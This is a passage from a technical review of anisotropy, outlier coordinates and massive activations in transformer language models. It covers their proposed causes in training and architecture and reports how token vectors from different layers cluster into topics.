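In GPT-2's layer 12, the top coordinate supplies 76% of the mean cosine, but the cosines with and without it still correlate with an *r*² of 0.819, so it mostly adds a constant. Removing the next two coordinates as well reduces *r*² to 0.232, although together they supply only 21% of the mean cosine. In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate supplies 88% of the mean cosine and also accounts for most of the variation, since the cosines without it have almost no relation to the original ones.

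In layers 2 to 9 of BERT, removing the most variable coordinate leaves an *r*² above 0.92 for distance, so no single coordinate dominates the distances. But removing the top cosine coordinate reduces *r*² for cosine to between 0.22 and 0.58. A coordinate with a large mean and a modest spread would have this effect. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 in that coordinate, and one value changes to 11. The dot product rises by 10, but the squared distance rises by only 1. Dividing by the vectors' lengths to get the cosine offsets part of this difference, but a large mean can still magnify small variations between tokens. Rogue dimensions should therefore distort spherical k-means much more than ordinary k-means in most of BERT's layers.

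GPT-2's distances follow a different pattern. In layer 9, removing one coordinate barely changes them, while removing three leaves an *r*² of 0.002. This would happen if several coordinates became huge in the same few tokens, because removing only one would still leave those tokens far from the rest.

The *r*² test uses random pairs, which are mostly unrelated words. It therefore shows what drives similarity overall, but not how often a token's nearest neighbours change, which is a limitation for clustering.

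### What the coordinates respond to

Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the most variable coordinate of each layer for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia. In many layers the values form two groups, one made up of full stops or of tokens in the first position. Clusters based on such a coordinate would mainly separate full stops and first tokens from everything else. That would be a poor result, but a different failure from the one Thompson and Mimno predicted.

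Luo and colleagues argue that the coordinates come from the models' representation of position. In BERT, coordinate 557 has the lowest value in 96.6% of token vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 has the lowest in 88%. The same coordinates stand out in the position vectors that the models add at layer 0, though in BERT only in the vector for the first position.

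They offer two further pieces of evidence, and both have weaknesses. They trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, and the outlying coordinates contributed most to its predictions. But they defined contribution as the classifier's weight times the coordinate's value, which favours coordinates with large values. The classifier also had no constant term, so it could have used a large, nearly constant coordinate as one, even if that coordinate contained no information about position.

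The other evidence comes from two RoBERTa models trained from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. The outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. However, the other model couldn't distinguish word orders and learned far less. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses between, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the model with position vectors. The outliers may have been missing because it predicted words so poorly.

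Word frequency is another possible explanation. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, compared BERT's values at coordinates 308 and 381 with how often each token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates. For coordinate 381 it peaked in the middle layers, and for 308 it was strong in the early layers and weakened towards the last ones. The general pattern remained when they left out the special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of each text.

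These explanations are hard to separate, because the full stop is one of the most frequent tokens in English and BERT's first token is always the same special marker. A coordinate that responds to one of these properties will therefore correlate with the others. Researchers studying BERT also report different coordinate numbers, perhaps because they used different trained copies. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found outliers in different places even in two released copies of the same BERT design.

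### Whether the model uses them

A coordinate could dominate cosine similarity and still have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by fixing one coordinate of one layer at zero and measuring how much the predictions changed:

$$I(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\|\,P_{i=0}(s)\big]$$

Here $P(s)$ is the model's probability distribution over words for input *s*, and $P_{i=0}(s)$ is the distribution after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The test covered the last four layers of each model and used 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2's last layer, the three coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on its predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but by far less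 than their share of the cosine similarity would suggest.

This may be possible because GPT-2 scores each candidate word by taking the dot product of the final vector with that word's output vector. If all the output vectors have nearly the same value in some coordinate, removing that coordinate changes every score by nearly the same amount. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they barely change.

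Kovaleva and colleagues set the normalisation gains and biases for coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in all 12 layers of BERT, changing 48 of its 110 million parameters. BERT's loss on hidden words, where lower is better, rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs of coordinates raised it only to 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Zeroing the two coordinates only in BERT's last layer did little harm. So the two studies are compatible despite appearing to conflict. The earlier layers pass on values that later layers need, even if the same coordinates of the final vector hardly affect the output.

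BERT can perform nearly as well without the outlier coordinates if they are disabled before it is trained for a particular task. Kovaleva and colleagues found that it then ended up within 3 points of the normal model on every task, whereas disabling the coordinates after that training lowered its scores by up to 44 points. The larger drop therefore doesn't prove that the coordinates contain irreplaceable information. Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether they carry information about meaning, by using cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. Zeroing the outliers raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. These gains are small, but they suggest that the coordinates contribute little to distinguishing senses.

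In newer models, some last-layer outliers clearly serve to favor common words. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions in each. Setting them to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model, but only from 42.7% to 42.5% in OPT-13B. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When only the outliers were kept, most of the models predicted almost only very common words, such as "the".

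Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers raise the probability of frequent words. Puccetti and colleagues found the reverse in BERT, which predicted frequent words more often after they disabled its outliers. The two studies used different models and defined outliers differently, so both results may be right. In the newer models, the outlier coordinates relate to the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, so clustering last-layer vectors would partly group tokens by how common that word is.

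### Massive activations in larger models

Larger models also have coordinates that become enormous in just a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value a "massive activation" if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates, usually at the first token and sometimes at full stops, line breaks or words such as "and" and "of". Other coordinates are large across many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none were coordinates where massive activations occur.

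GPT-2 has both kinds. Its massive activations occur only in the first token, which probably explains the odd distance results for its middle layers. These activations can't explain the 76% share in layer 12, because the coordinate with that share has to be large in most tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the values contain information by setting them to zero or replacing them with their averages over many texts. Setting just four of them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions, while using the averages left its perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. The model therefore depends on the values being large, but not on their varying with the text. They act as constants that attract attention from later tokens, which adds nearly the same vector to each token's update.

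*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. Replacing the activations with their averages was almost always harmless, but the effect of zeroing them varied widely. Perplexity rose from 7 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 30.42 to 30.57 in GPT-2. Zeroing can't distinguish a model that needs the information in a value from one that only needs some constant there. The same problem affects *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which zeroing six dominant activations in the small model Pythia 160M reduced its accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it at about 41%.

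In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks produce the massive activations and a few late blocks cancel them by adding opposite values, so they occur only in the intermediate layers. Changing the normalisation suppressed the massive activations without making the models worse at predicting text. According to Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, a single input coordinate of one feed-forward network controls whether a token develops massive activations.

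The more important finding for clustering comes from *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In Qwen3-4B, the first token's values jump in layer 7, and from then on its vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. The vector therefore contains almost no information about the word in that position.

One such token can also make a whole text look almost one-dimensional. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measured how evenly the vectors of one text spread over different directions, using an entropy that is near zero when a single direction dominates. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy fell to 0.02 bits, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits when the researchers stopped one early layer's feed-forward network from adding to the first token. Low entropy in the middle layers of a current model may therefore reflect one token per text, while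 the other tokens' vectors are much more varied.

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, take a more favourable view of extreme coordinates and argue that some carry information about a text's subject. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the models on exam questions from 57 subjects. Removing the coordinate whose loss did the most damage in each subject reduced Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%. Again, this shows only that the model depends on those coordinates. Their analysis of individual tokens is more relevant to clustering. In one biology question, coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B averaged 2,048 at the marker that opens the text, but its next-highest values included 147 for "biology" and 138 for "Krebs", as in the Krebs cycle.

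Across a set of biology questions, 84% of the 100 tokens with the highest values in this coordinate were biology terms. That share is partly due to how many such terms the questions contain. But the coordinates do differ in which tokens they pick out. Coordinate 1046 responds to numbers and symbols in mathematics questions, and 44% of its top tokens in the same biology questions were general words. If Roh and colleagues are right, one coordinate can contain both a huge constant at the start of a text and a smaller signal about its topic. Deleting the coordinate would then remove both, whereas leaving the opening token out of the clustering would remove only the constant.

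## Why do transformers become anisotropic, and do all of them?

Not all transformers are anisotropic. Su and Collier (2022) found mean cosine similarities above 0.90 in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, while the large and XL versions were close to isotropic. Researchers can explain fairly well why a model's stored word vectors drift away from the origin. Anisotropy in the hidden layers, whose vectors people usually cluster, is harder to explain, and every proposed cause has exceptions.

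A language model uses an input matrix of word vectors to supply the layer 0 vectors and an output matrix of word vectors to score candidate words. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 use the same matrix for both, which is called weight tying. The vectors in these matrices do not depend on context, so an explanation of their geometry may not apply to layers 1 to 12.

### Rare words and the softmax loss

Gao and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "representation degeneration" for the bunching of stored word vectors. According to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), they attributed it mainly to weight tying and to the training objective. That objective uses the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. If $h$ is the final hidden vector, $e_i$ is the output vector of word *i* and *t* is the correct word, then

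$$p_i = \frac{\exp(e_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j \cdot h)}, \qquad L = -\log p_t$$

A word that is almost never correct affects the loss *L* almost entirely through its own term in the denominator, so training lowers $e_i \cdot h$ for every *h* that occurs. If all the hidden vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin, moving the word's embedding in a single direction lowers the dot product in every context. The embeddings of rare words all move in that direction and end up close together. If the hidden vectors surround the origin, no such direction exists, because lowering the dot product with one hidden vector raises it with another on the opposite side.

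The argument therefore works only if the hidden vectors already lean to one side. It explains how that lean could bunch the stored vectors of rare words together, but not what causes the lean.

### The gradient that all the other words share

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, build on a more general account by Biś and colleagues (2021), known as the "common enemy effect". It follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to each output vector:

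$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h$$

Here $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other word. Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct word's vector moves towards *h* and all the others move in the direction −*h*, each in proportion to its predicted probability. This direction changes with every prediction, but each time tens of thousands of vectors move in it together. Common words are often the correct answer and get pulled back, which seldom happens to rare words.

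BERT's vocabulary includes 994 spare tokens that never occurred in its training text, so training only ever pushed their output vectors away from hidden vectors. These output vectors have an average cosine of 0.63 with those of some of the rarest real tokens and 0.27 with those of very common ones such as "to", which suggests that the rare tokens drifted in a similar direction to the spare ones.

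The drift shifts the stored vectors together without changing their relative positions much. Subtracting the mean vector raises the partition ratio of GPT-2's matrix from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the anisotropy in this matrix comes from an offset that the vectors share.

### How the Adam optimiser moves the mean

The common enemy effect can't produce an offset by itself. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all the output vectors add up to zero:

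$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big)\,h = 0$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same step size, so the correct word's large step towards *h* exactly balances the other words' small steps away from it, and the mean output vector does not move.

Most language models use a different optimiser, Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average, for a word's embedding, is roughly proportional to how often the word occurs. For the same gradient, Adam therefore moves the embedding of a word that is 100 times rarer about 10 times as far.

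Suppose a vocabulary has three words with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. With SGD and a step size of 1, their vectors move by 0.5*h*, −0.3*h* and −0.2*h*, where *h* is the hidden vector, and these steps sum to zero. If the third word is rare and Adam makes its step ten times larger, the total is −1.8*h*, and the mean vector moves by −0.6*h*. Over many predictions, these shifts in the mean tend to cancel unless the hidden vectors share a direction on average, so this explanation also requires that they do.

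Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk designed Coupled Adam to test the explanation. It replaces each word's running average with the average over the whole vocabulary. They used it only for the word vectors. The table gives their results for 125-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Optimiser for word vectors | Length of mean vector ÷ mean length | Partition ratio | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
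| Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 2.97 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.00 |

With Coupled Adam, the offset almost disappeared and the model predicted text slightly better. The correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the offset in the embedding matrix, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

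A small offset remained in larger models trained with Coupled Adam. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the mean vector's length was 0.14 times the average vector length, compared with 0.41 under Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause. A tied matrix also receives gradients through the input layer, and those need not add up to zero.

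### Does the drift reach the hidden layers?

In a model with separate input and output matrices, an offset shared by all the output vectors can't affect the hidden layers, because it changes every word's score equally and so leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses this fact to stabilise training by subtracting the mean output vector after every step.

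Differences in word frequency could contribute to anisotropy in the last layer. If the output vectors of common words lie on one side of the origin, a model can raise the probability of those words in every context by giving all its final hidden vectors a component in that direction. GPT-2's output layer has no bias term for each word, so a constant component would be a convenient way to represent that some words are more common than others. This would fit Macocco and colleagues' finding that outlier coordinates in newer models raise the probability of frequent words. For GPT-2 it is a conjecture, and it would not explain anisotropy in earlier layers.

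With weight tying, the drift can also enter the model through the input embeddings, because they share a matrix with the output embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two OLMo-1B models, one with a tied matrix and one with separate matrices. After alignment with a linear map, the tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the other model's output matrix, but only 0.53 with its input matrix. The separate input matrix changed little early in training. After 20,000 steps, its vectors still had a cosine of about 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors.

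So in a tied model, training for the output layer mostly determines the layer 0 vectors, including any drift. This probably contributes to GPT-2's high mean cosine at layer 0. BERT and RoBERTa also tie their matrices, but their layer 0 values are much lower, likely in part because common words, whose vectors drift least, make up most of running text. In both models the mean cosine rises far above its layer 0 value in later layers, so most of the common offset must arise inside the network.

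### The case for self-attention

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* looks for the cause in the architecture. If rare words were the whole explanation, models that work with characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. The researchers measured mean cosines in CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5 on Wikipedia text, and all four were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others, and ByT5's decoder had extremely high mean cosines.

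This result weakens the rare-word explanation but doesn't rule it out. Many of the 256 possible byte values rarely appear in English text, so a byte-level model also has rare vocabulary items.

Anisotropy also occurs in some transformers trained on speech or images. Three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, had high mean cosines in every layer. Among the image models, BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, but ViT had low mean cosines throughout and MiT appeared isotropic. Both ViT and MiT use self-attention, so self-attention doesn't guarantee anisotropy. The convolutional image networks were isotropic, except for ResNet-50.

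Anisotropy can also arise without self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that doesn't use it. Those states are the model's running memory, so they aren't directly comparable to a transformer's token vectors.

#### Untrained blocks

The researchers also passed random vectors through a single untrained transformer block with BERT's starting weights, adding a common offset of varying size to the inputs. At every offset size, the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs.

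Averaging can explain this. Suppose each token's vector has a shared part with squared length 0.1 and an individual part with squared length 0.9, so the mean cosine is 0.1. Untrained attention spreads almost evenly over a long text, so the individual parts nearly cancel in the average while the shared part remains. Random weights then turn the shared part in a new direction, and the block adds the result to the original vector. If the weights preserve the shared part's length, the sum has a shared part with squared length 0.2, and the mean cosine rises to 0.2/1.1, or 0.18.

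Small increases like this could add up over many layers. But the experiment measured the output of the whole block, including its feed-forward network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. It also can't show what happens after training changes the weights.

#### Sharp attention

Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the others, and the softmax of their dot products determines how much weight each token receives. In checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models, the average query and average key drifted along the same line during training, in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. The dot products grew, and attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. The researchers infer that anisotropy helps a model produce sharp attention.

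The algebra supports only part of this. Write each query as the average query plus a remainder, $q_i = \bar q + q'_i$, and each key as $k_j = \bar k + k'_j$. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q'_i \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k'_j + q'_i \cdot k'_j$$

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them, and a component shared by all keys has no effect on the attention weights. The average query and average key can therefore grow along the same line and produce very large dot products without making attention any sharper. A component shared by all queries can still be useful, because the third term then gives every token the same preference for certain keys, such as that of the first token, which can sharpen attention.

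BERT also adds a learned bias to its queries and keys, so they can share a direction even if the hidden vectors don't. The researchers acknowledge they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy, but they show that the two develop together in MultiBERT.

They also conclude that anisotropy isn't always related to drift, because in some models, including HuBERT, the length of the mean vector didn't rise and fall with the mean cosine across layers. This mismatch is probably due to the choice of measure, since the mean vector's length is informative only relative to the lengths of the individual vectors, which can change greatly between layers.

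### Word frequency and gradients along few directions

Bernas and colleagues propose a different explanation of how word frequency leads to anisotropy. They tracked stored word vectors across training checkpoints and found that in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent words stayed closer to their average position. The correlation between a word's log frequency and its distance from that position was about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.2 and 0.1.

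The theory treats the vectors around a word as points on a curved surface. When a point is a small distance *t* along the surface, its distance from the tangent plane is proportional to *t*². If the curvature is 1 and *t* is 0.1, that distance is only about 0.005. The gradient of a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so training strengthens directions within the tangent plane far more than directions perpendicular to it. Later vectors then depend even more on those few tangent directions, so training strengthens them further.

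Bernas and colleagues tested this on ten models. For each layer, they found the few directions along which vectors varied the most early in training, and compared the gradients along them with the gradients along an equal number of perpendicular directions. The gradients were usually much larger along the chosen directions, especially in the early checkpoints. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, the ratio between the two sets of gradients was 20.6 early in training and 1.6 late.

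This is weaker support than it seems. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of output gradients and inputs, so it tends to be larger along directions in which the inputs vary more, whether or not the surface is curved. The comparison directions matched the chosen ones in number but not in variance, so a ratio above 1 would be likely even if the theory were wrong. The test also subtracts the mean of the vectors first, so its result concerns uneven variance and can't explain the common offset that raises the mean cosine.

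### Which large models are isotropic?

The four sizes of GPT-2 have the same basic design, training objective and source of training text, and all tie their input and output embedding matrices. If only the two smaller ones have a high mean cosine, none of these shared features is enough to cause it.

*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found a second group of exceptions, the large models in EleutherAI's Pythia family. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk list the paper among studies that use the mean cosine or the partition ratio, and Machina and Mercer's released code (*isotropy_transformers*, as catalogued by Ecosyste.ms) covers both. A large common offset would affect either measure, so "isotropic" here means at least that the vectors have no such offset.

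The absence of weight tying, which some researchers credit for isotropy, can't fully explain it. As Lopardo and colleagues note, every Pythia model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, has separate input and output embedding matrices, so this can't explain why the large models differ from the small ones. The larger GPT-2 models are also close to isotropic, even though their matrices are tied.

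Machina and Mercer's analysis points to the final layer normalisation, which they say is optimised for isotropy in the large Pythia models. This is mathematically plausible. In the earlier example, where one coordinate always equals 3, a learned gain of zero for that coordinate would lower the cosine from 0.9 to 0 for tokens with perpendicular remainders. A learned bias could also cancel an offset.

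If so, the finding is compatible with much of the evidence for the self-attention explanation. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* looks for high mean cosines in any layer, and a model can have anisotropic middle layers but an isotropic final output. The stronger claim that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention is harder to defend, given the paper's own results for ViT and MiT.

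Size alone doesn't make a model isotropic either, at least when isotropy is measured by how evenly variance is spread across coordinates. Parupudi computed one vector per sentence with 19 models and classed a model as anisotropic if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an even share would be about 0.02%. Plain language models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B exceeded the threshold, as did the much smaller Pythia-410M, but multilingual BERT did not.

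Comparisons between model sizes are also hard to interpret because developers change other settings along with size, and those settings could cause the differences. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger batches of training text consistently raised effective rank, which is roughly a count of the dimensions in use. Reducing weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, lowered effective rank substantially.

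### Input vectors and hidden layers in newer models

Many current models no longer tie their input and output embedding matrices. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. Qwen3 ties them in its models with up to 4 billion parameters and separates them in those with 8 billion or more. GPT-2's high mean cosine at layer 0 is therefore a poor guide to newer models, though some of them also have anisotropic input vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the input matrices of six modern models and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times the anisotropy of the next highest.

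In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent profiles of isotropy across hidden layers. They gave five models multiple-choice questions and computed IsoScore from the last token of each prompt. In all five, IsoScore rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later part of the network and then dropped sharply.

| Model | Hidden layers | Layers between which IsoScore drops |
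|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14 and 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 and 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 18 and 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 and 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 26 and 27 |

At the layer where isotropy dropped, the vectors separated into groups that matched the answer choices. This could account for much of the drop, because the centres of four groups span at most three directions, and when the groups are far apart, most of the variance lies in those directions. When Coskun and colleagues prevented the drop by raising isotropy at that layer, the models answered less accurately. In this case, low isotropy seems to be a by-product of the model choosing an answer.

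The profile may look different for ordinary text, where the tokens don't fall into a few answer groups. Coskun and colleagues used only last tokens, so their profile doesn't contradict the near-zero entropy in LLaMA3 8B's middle layers, which came from the first token of each text. IsoScore ignores the common offset, so a layer at the peak of these curves could still have a high mean cosine.

### Experiments on the hidden layers themselves

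Changing how a model is trained can change its hidden vectors even if the architecture stays the same. Contrastive training, for example, teaches a model to give related texts a high cosine and unrelated texts a low one, which works against a common offset. In Parupudi's comparison, Mistral-7B had concentrated variance, but SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a contrastively trained model built on it, did not. Such training doesn't always work, since E5-Mistral was also built on Mistral-7B and trained similarly but stayed above the threshold. Still, the SFR model shows that a network with full self-attention can produce well-spread sentence vectors.

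*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of Sheared-Llama-1.3B and Llama 2-7B that other researchers had converted to use context on both sides of a word. The converted models were more anisotropic in all layers, with higher average cosines between random words. This is further evidence against Bihani and Rayz's suggestion that one-sided context causes anisotropy. However, the conversion also involved extra training on masked words, so the two-sided context may not have caused the increase. When contrastive training followed the conversion, the models did better on most of the word-meaning tests.

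The softmax gradient combined with Adam is an established cause of the common offset in the embedding matrix. The experiments on hidden layers show that training can increase or reduce anisotropy, and that an early feed-forward network can make a whole text look one-dimensional through its first token. They don't show that rare words, Adam or sharp attention cause the high mean cosines in layers 1 to 12 of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

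## What happened when researchers clustered tokens from different layers?

Thompson and Mimno clustered token vectors from layers 10, 11 and 12 of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT's vectors formed clusters with clear themes in all three layers. GPT-2's did so in layers 10 and 11 but not in layer 12, and RoBERTa's did not in any of the three. The researchers had predicted GPT-2's failure in layer 12 from that layer's anisotropy, but RoBERTa's failure surprised them.

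### The texts and the clustering

The experiment used three collections of English text.

| Collection | Documents | Word types | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 1,000 | 22,000 | 1.2 million |
| US Supreme Court opinions, 1980–2019 | 5,300 | 58,000 | 10.8 million |
| Amazon product reviews | 100,000 | 52,000 | 9.4 million |

Thompson and Mimno compared layers using only the Wikipedia articles, which they considered the easiest case because they resemble the models' training text. They then tested only the successful layers on the court opinions, which are long and full of legal terms, and on the reviews, which are short and informal.

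The researchers gave each model the longest blocks of text it accepts, rather than single sentences, so very few tokens were in the first position, where GPT-2 and RoBERTa produce unusual vectors. Before clustering, they dropped every word that occurred in more than 25% of the documents or in fewer than five. For Wikipedia, the upper limit was 250 articles, low enough to exclude "the", "of" and the full stop. Some rogue dimensions respond to exactly these tokens, so the filter removed one known source of bad clusters. The dropped words stayed in the models' input as context.

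The researchers then used spherical k-means to sort the remaining tokens into 50, 100 or 500 clusters. They ran it ten times for each combination of model, layer and number of clusters *K*, producing 270 clusterings, and compared the results with LDA topic models with the same numbers of topics. Combining several layers gave no improvement.

### How they scored the clusters

Let $P(w \mid z)$ be the share of cluster *z*'s tokens that belong to word type *w*. Word entropy measures how widely a cluster spreads over the vocabulary:

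$$H(z) = -\sum_w P(w \mid z)\,\log P(w \mid z)$$

It is 0 if every token in the cluster is the same word, and its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10 for Wikipedia. A cluster with a very low value is too narrow to be a theme, and one with a very high value is too general.

Exclusivity measures how far a word belongs to one cluster and not to the others:

$$\text{exclusivity}(w, z) = \frac{P(w \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} P(w \mid z')}$$

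A cluster's score is the average over its 20 most common words. The score is near 1 if those words rarely occur in other clusters and near 0 if they are common in many.

The two coherence scores check whether a cluster's top 20 words actually occur together. Internal coherence uses the collection itself. If $D(w_i)$ is the number of documents that contain a word and $D(w_i, w_j)$ the number that contain both words, then

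$$\text{internal} = \sum_i \sum_{j<i} \log \frac{D(w_i, w_j) + \epsilon}{D(w_i)}$$

External coherence uses a large collection of *New York Times* articles, and estimates each probability from the number of 25-word windows in which the words appear:

$$\text{external} = \sum_i \sum_{j<i} \log \frac{P(w_i, w_j) + \epsilon}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}$$

The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ prevents taking the logarithm of zero. A cluster gets no coherence score if fewer than ten of its words appear in the newspaper collection.

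### What complete collapse would look like

Thompson and Mimno expected no usable topics from GPT-2's last layer, because Ethayarajh had found almost perfect similarity there. Their prediction was only verbal, but it is easy to make exact. Suppose that a token's cluster is independent of which word it is. Then $P(w \mid z) = P(w)$ for every cluster, so each cluster has the same mix of words as the whole collection. This is the extreme form of cluster collapse, the failure in which every cluster shows roughly the corpus word distribution instead of a distinct theme. Exclusivity becomes

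$$\frac{P(w)}{K\,P(w)} = \frac{1}{K}$$

or 0.02 for 50 clusters, 0.01 for 100 and 0.002 for 500. The entropy of every cluster equals the entropy of the corpus, $H(W)$. No clustering can have a higher average entropy than this, if larger clusters count for more in proportion to their size, because

$$\sum_z P(z)\,H(z) = H(W) - I(W; Z) \le H(W)$$

Here $I(W; Z)$ is the mutual information between word and cluster, which measures how much knowing a token's cluster reduces uncertainty about its word. It is never negative and is zero under complete collapse. A collapsed clustering should therefore have very low exclusivity and very high entropy.

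Even randomly assigned clusters would have somewhat lower entropy than the corpus. With 500 clusters, the average Wikipedia cluster has at most 2,400 tokens, too few to contain 22,000 word types in their correct proportions. Shuffling tokens at random among clusters of the same sizes would give a fairer baseline, but Thompson and Mimno compared their clusters only with LDA.

### Where the clusters worked

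The table summarises the results on Wikipedia.

| Vectors | Word entropy | Exclusivity | Internal coherence | External coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layers 10–12 | Fairly low | At least as high as LDA's | Similar to LDA's for smaller *K*, lower at 500 | Similar to LDA's for smaller *K*, higher at 500 |
| GPT-2, layers 10 and 11 | Better than layer 12 | Better than layer 12 | Very low in layer 10 at *K* = 500 | Higher than LDA's at *K* = 500 |
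| GPT-2, layer 12 | Low | Low | Fairly good | Poor |
| RoBERTa, layers 10–12 | High | Very low | Fairly good | Fairly good |

BERT's three layers differed little, with layer 12 slightly ahead when there were many clusters.

The working clusters could also separate different uses of one word. In BERT's layer 12, "land" was a top word in one cluster with "arrived", "landing" and "sailed", and in another with "property", "acres" and "farm". In GPT-2's layer 11, it appeared with "landed" and "ashore" in one cluster and with "forest" and "mountain" in another. LDA also had two topics for "land", one about coasts and one about real estate, but neither captured the verb. For "metal", all three methods separated the material from the style of music.

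These examples are favourable because Thompson and Mimno found them by searching for words that ranked high in clusters with very different vocabularies. Still, one would expect the clusters to do better than LDA on "land", because LDA ignores word order and so can't use grammar to tell a verb from a noun.

Grammar influenced the clusters in general. The researchers again used entropy to measure how mixed the parts of speech were among each cluster's top 20 words. The median was 1.11 for LDA, 0.86 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2. One BERT cluster contained only years and similar numbers, and a typical GPT-2 cluster contained "knew", "discovers" and "learned". Someone looking for a collection's subjects will therefore also get clusters of verbs or dates.

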